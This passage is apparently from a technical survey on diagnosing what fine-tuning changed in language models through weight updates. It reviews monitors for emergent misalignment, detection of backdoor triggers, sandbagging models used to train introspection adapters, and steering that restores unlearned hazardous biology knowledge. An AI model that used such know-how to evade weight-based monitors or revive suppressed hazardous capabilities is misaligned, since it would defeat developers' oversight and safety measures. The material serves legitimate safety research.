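As with weight swaps, testing changes to only one of the two recipes can miss a cause. Suppose B loses the ability only because it combines a high learning rate with repetitive data. Replacing either ingredient in B will restore the ability, but adding either one alone to A will do no harm, so testing only additions to A would wrongly suggest that neither matters. Once the single changes have identified two or three likely causes, a full factorial experiment on those can measure how they interact.

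A cause found on one base model may not apply to others. *HyperRepair* cites work by Springer and colleagues that found longer pretraining can make models more sensitive to parameter changes. A general rule about a recipe requires repeating at least the decisive comparison on a second base model.

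## What can weight updates reveal when they are tied to known behaviour?

Swapping weights and retraining both take a lot of computation, and neither describes what fine-tuning did to the model. More direct methods compare an update with others whose effects are known, measure how closely the model's activations align with it, or train the model to describe it. These methods provide the strongest evidence that an update can reveal a change in behaviour.

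### Subtracting two opposite fine-tunes

Contrastive weight steering finds a direction in weight space for a behaviour such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Its developers have the model answer simple questions under two system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation). One prompt asks for the behaviour and the other for its opposite. They then remove the prompts and fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of answers. If the two copies have weights θ₊ and θ₋, the direction is

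w = θ₊ − θ₋ = Δ₊ − Δ₋

The subtraction removes whatever the two updates share, such as changes from learning the style of the questions. The cosine between a new update τ and this direction is

cos(τ, w) = [ ‖Δ₊‖·cos(τ, Δ₊) − ‖Δ₋‖·cos(τ, Δ₋) ] / ‖w‖

Suppose Δ₊ and Δ₋ have equal norms and a cosine of 0.8 with each other. A new update has cosines of 0.20 with Δ₊ and 0.15 with Δ₋, and a control update has a cosine of 0.17 with both. The two updates have similar cosines with Δ₊, but with w, the difference Δ₊ − Δ₋, the new update has a cosine of 0.08 and the control has a cosine of zero.

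The developers tested this on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. They built "evil" directions from personality questions and from the misalignment datasets themselves, and measured the cosine between these directions and updates from fine-tuning on misalignment or control data. Apart from a few exceptions, the cosine separated the misalignment updates from the control updates. The test didn't need a prompt that made the model misbehave, which would help with models that misbehave only in rare situations.

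Adding a multiple of w to a model's weights also changed its behaviour in the intended way. On sycophancy tests unlike the training questions, this worked better than steering the activations, especially for changing the content of an answer and not just its tone. This is evidence that the direction represents the trait.

The developers call the monitoring evidence preliminary. Their tasks were simple and controlled, and they doubt that anyone could act on a single, possibly unreliable number. The direction may also capture only the kinds of misalignment that people can recognise and write prompts for. Monitoring worked better on LoRA fine-tunes than on full fine-tunes, so the method may be weaker on updates from full training.

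### A labelled direction can still fail

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) shows that a direction tied to a known behaviour can be almost orthogonal to finished weight updates. The direction is the gradient of a misalignment score (the "margin") at the weights before fine-tuning, where a small step along it raises the score fastest. Three finished updates from the paper's misalignment experiments had cosines of only 0.0028 to 0.0037 with this gradient.

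These values are far above the random baseline for about ten billion weights. But a single training step on insecure code had a cosine five to seven times as large, and a single step on harmless chat had an even larger one. So the gradient couldn't distinguish harmful training from harmless training.

According to the paper, a small cosine doesn't mean the update failed to raise the margin. A finished update is much longer than a single step, so it can raise the margin a lot while pointing mostly in other directions, and the gradient changes as the weights change. The same problem affects a gradient taken at the base weights to find which layers contributed to the loss of an ability, so the path-averaged gradient is safer for this purpose.

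Activations gave a clearer separation in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026). The researchers defined seven directions in activation space for alignment-related traits and tracked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters along them during LoRA fine-tuning. On 468 checkpoints from three held-out datasets, their monitors missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the others.

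On a fourth dataset, harmless fine-tuning also shifted the activations a lot, so the size of the shift alone would have been misleading. The pattern of change across the seven traits still separated the harmless runs from the dangerous ones.

### Watch the Weights

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, don't need to choose a behaviour in advance. They take the strongest directions of an update and check which inputs produce unusual activations along them:

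1. Subtract the base weights from W_o and W_down in every layer. These are the matrices that write to the running sum.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of each difference and keep the 20 strongest output directions, which gives 40 per layer.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. For each direction u, record the lowest and highest cosine between u and the activations after that layer.
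4. Flag any new input that falls outside one of these ranges.

The fourth step produces few false positives if there is enough ordinary data. Among n ordinary inputs, a new one has a 2/n chance of being the highest or lowest along one direction, because every input is equally likely to be. With t directions, the false positive rate is at most about 2t/n. For a 32-layer model with the last three layers left out, as in the study, t is 1,160. With 45,000 calibration conversations, the limit is about 5%, and the measured rates were all below 1%.

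Zhong and Raghunathan give a reason to expect a learned behaviour to appear among the strongest directions of a weight update. If plain gradient descent kept fitting a single input v, every step would change the matrix by some column vector times vᵀ, so the total update would have rank 1. Similarly, many training examples with the same feature should shift the weights in a few directions.

The paper tested the method on models with backdoors that make them drop their safety rules when a secret trigger appears in the prompt. It reports that the method caught 93% to 100% of triggered responses in nine setups, but its table gives 66.7% for one of them. The triggers in that model were "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations. With rarer trigger words, the rate rose only to 69.7%. On fully fine-tuned models, the method caught 93% to 100%.

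One comparison shows what the directions add to a norm. On five models poisoned during reinforcement learning, Zhong and Raghunathan also tried flagging inputs where the base and fine-tuned models' activations differed most in size, with the threshold set to flag about 2% of ordinary prompts.

| Poisoned model | Triggered prompts flagged, weight directions | Triggered prompts flagged, activation norm | Harmful prompts without trigger flagged, activation norm |
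|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 97.4% | 39.0% |
| 2 | 100% | 96.5% | 84.7% |
| 3 | 100% | 11.5% | 71.6% |
| 4 | 100% | 51.8% | 73.5% |
| 5 | 100% | 19.8% | 69.7% |

Training had taught these models both to refuse harmful requests and to obey the trigger. Either behaviour can produce a large activation difference, so the norm doesn't distinguish them, but separate directions can. Subtracting the base weights also mattered. When the researchers decomposed the fine-tuned weights without subtracting them, the method still worked perfectly on two models but caught only 6% to 41% of triggered prompts on the other three, even with a false positive rate near 10%.

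### Recovering knowledge that training had suppressed

Zhong and Raghunathan also studied unlearning, in which developers train a model to lose certain knowledge on purpose. One model had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity. When an input triggered a flag along direction u, they removed that direction from the activations a:

a − (a·u)·u

| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | MMLU |
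|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 |
| After unlearning | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 |
| Steered, 0.94% false positives | 39.7 | 31.4 | 56.5 |
| Steered, 8.54% false positives | 56.2 | 34.3 | 57.0 |

Steering with the looser threshold restored 77% of the lost biology score and 39% of the lost cybersecurity score. Much of the biology knowledge was therefore still in the model, and a few directions of the update were blocking its use. This is causal evidence about a capability loss, and getting it required no training data.

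The method did worse on a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books. It flagged 91% of responses about the books, but steering didn't bring the facts back. One steered answer named R. L. Stine as the author. The training may have overwritten the facts, or steering may have been the wrong way to recover them.

The researchers then applied the method to ordinary instruction-tuned models. They ran a million conversations through OLMo 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and had GPT-5.1 summarise the conversations that gave the most extreme activations along each direction. For Qwen, 26 summaries mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. On 50 prompts where emoji would be suitable, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

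So the method pointed to a real behaviour in Qwen, but the number of directions was a poor guide to the other two models. Political content made up 2% to 4% of the OLMo training examples that Zhong and Raghunathan sampled, yet no OLMo summary mentioned it. They recommend behavioural tests as the main check and note that the audit can find only behaviour that occurs in the conversations it uses.

### Training a model to describe its own update

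Goel and colleagues turn the problem into supervised learning, in a method they call Diff Interpretation Tuning. They first create thousands of updates whose effects they know, and then train one LoRA adapter that makes any of the updated models describe its own change. If ΔW_i is a known update and C is the adapter's update, the model that answers the question has the weights

W_base + ΔW_i + C

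Only C is trained, using the usual supervised fine-tuning loss, with a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" as the prompt and the known answer as the target. C has to work with every ΔW_i, so it can succeed only by making the model's answer depend on the update.

The main test used 4,760 rank-1 updates, each trained to make the model refer to one topic, such as basketball, only when the prompt began with a secret code. The adapter was trained on 4,660 of them, and the other 100 were held out. For Qwen3-4B, training the full set of updates cost about $77 in computing time, or less than two cents each, not counting the cost of generating text for them. Another language model scored each guess from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical).

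| Test | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly, without the adapter | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 20 ordinary questions with the secret code | 4.73 | 4.62 |
| Adapter, rank-1 updates | 4.76 | 4.82 |
| Adapter, rank-64 updates | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Adapter, full fine-tuning | 2.75 | 4.58 |
| Adapter, updates that taught a news story | 1.25 | 1.08 |

The adapter did about as well without the code as 20 questions did with it. On fully fine-tuned copies of Qwen, its guesses averaged 2.75, with 31% getting the top score and 43% the lowest. These models still had the hidden behaviour, since 20 questions with the code scored 4.53 on them. The full fine-tunes also used a learning rate 100 times lower, so the weaker result may come from differences in the size or shape of the update as well as its rank. Adapters with ranks above 16 did no better on these models.

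The last row shows a more serious limit. An adapter trained on topics couldn't describe an update that taught a news story, although a separate adapter trained on news stories scored 4.22 on Qwen. Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter specifically to recover the secret code, but it got none of 100 codes right on any of the five models they tested.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) applies the same idea to a wider range of behaviours. It adds a preference-training stage to reduce invented reports. This stage uses the adapter's answers about models held out from the first stage, each scored for accuracy. The training set includes 28 "sandbaggers", models that answer maths questions correctly only when given a password. An adapter might therefore learn to report a hidden ability if its training included models that hide abilities. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted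 Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies alignment changes that nobody planted deliberately, which is closer to the situation of an analyst with an unexplained problem.

### Moving an update to the next model version

An update that carries a behaviour might also produce it in a slightly different base model. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, subtracted the weights of base Llama 3.0 8B from those of its instruction-tuned version and added the difference to base Llama 3.1 8B. They also tried the reverse. The table shows how many points each score changed relative to the base model that received the update. MATH is a set of competition problems.

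| Update from | Added to | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 | Llama 3.0 | +25.5 | +11.5 | +9.2 | −1.8 | +42.1 |
| Llama 3.0 | Llama 3.1 | +23.2 | +10.6 | +10.7 | −1.7 | +46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 | +29.9 | +31.0 | +9.4 | +6.1 | +44.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.0 | +27.2 | +27.4 | +3.6 | +3.3 | +42.1 |

The 3.0 update raised the Llama 3.1 base model's IFEval score from 36.4% to 83.3%, slightly above the 80.5% of Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama 3.1. On MATH, the 3.0 update added 11 or 12 points to either base and the 3.1 update added 27 or 31, so the gain depended mostly on the update rather than the base.

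The small loss on MMLU transferred too, with the 3.0 update lowering the score by 1.8 points on its own base and by 1.7 points on the newer one. The drop could reflect a change in how the model answers multiple-choice questions rather than a loss of knowledge.

Transfer also has limits. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B on the same maths data and exchanged the updates between them. The update from the first checkpoint raised that checkpoint's GSM8K score from 13.2% to 45.1%. The same update, with the same norm and direction, cut the last checkpoint's score from 65.5% to 19.6%. The update from the fourth checkpoint, however, raised the last checkpoint's score to 77.1%, slightly above the 75.5% it reached when fine-tuned directly.

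Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between models that are close in weight space. A known link between an update and a behaviour may therefore hold only for one base model and models close to it.

### Would these methods explain an unexpected loss?

These methods link weight updates to behaviour, which a norm or cosine alone does not do. They use updates with known effects, find the inputs that activate a direction, or run a benchmark after moving the update. But none of the experiments above started with a training regime that had unexpectedly lost an ability and then identified the cause. In the unlearning experiment, the researchers already knew which knowledge the developers had tried to remove.

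An unexpected loss is probably harder to find than a planted behaviour. Training on many examples of one behaviour pushes the weights in a consistent direction, but an ability can fail in many different ways. For example, the random noise that ruined Qwen3-0.6B's maths in Altaf's experiment has no strong directions to monitor, and its cosine with any direction built from right and wrong maths answers would be close to zero. A low score on these methods therefore wouldn't show that regime B had left the ability intact.

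Weight updates tied to known behaviour should work better when B has suppressed the ability, for example by learning to give short answers. An analyst could fine-tune one copy of the base model on long worked solutions and another on short answers, then subtract the first copy's weights from the second's to get a short-answer direction. The analyst could check whether B's update has a higher cosine similarity with this direction than A's does. Removing the direction from B's update and retesting the lost ability would show whether it caused the loss.

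A fair test of the methods would need many runs with the training records hidden. Some runs should have lost an ability by accident, and others should have kept it despite updates of the same size. Researchers would then use each method to try to identify the damaged runs and the lost ability before anyone ran the benchmarks.
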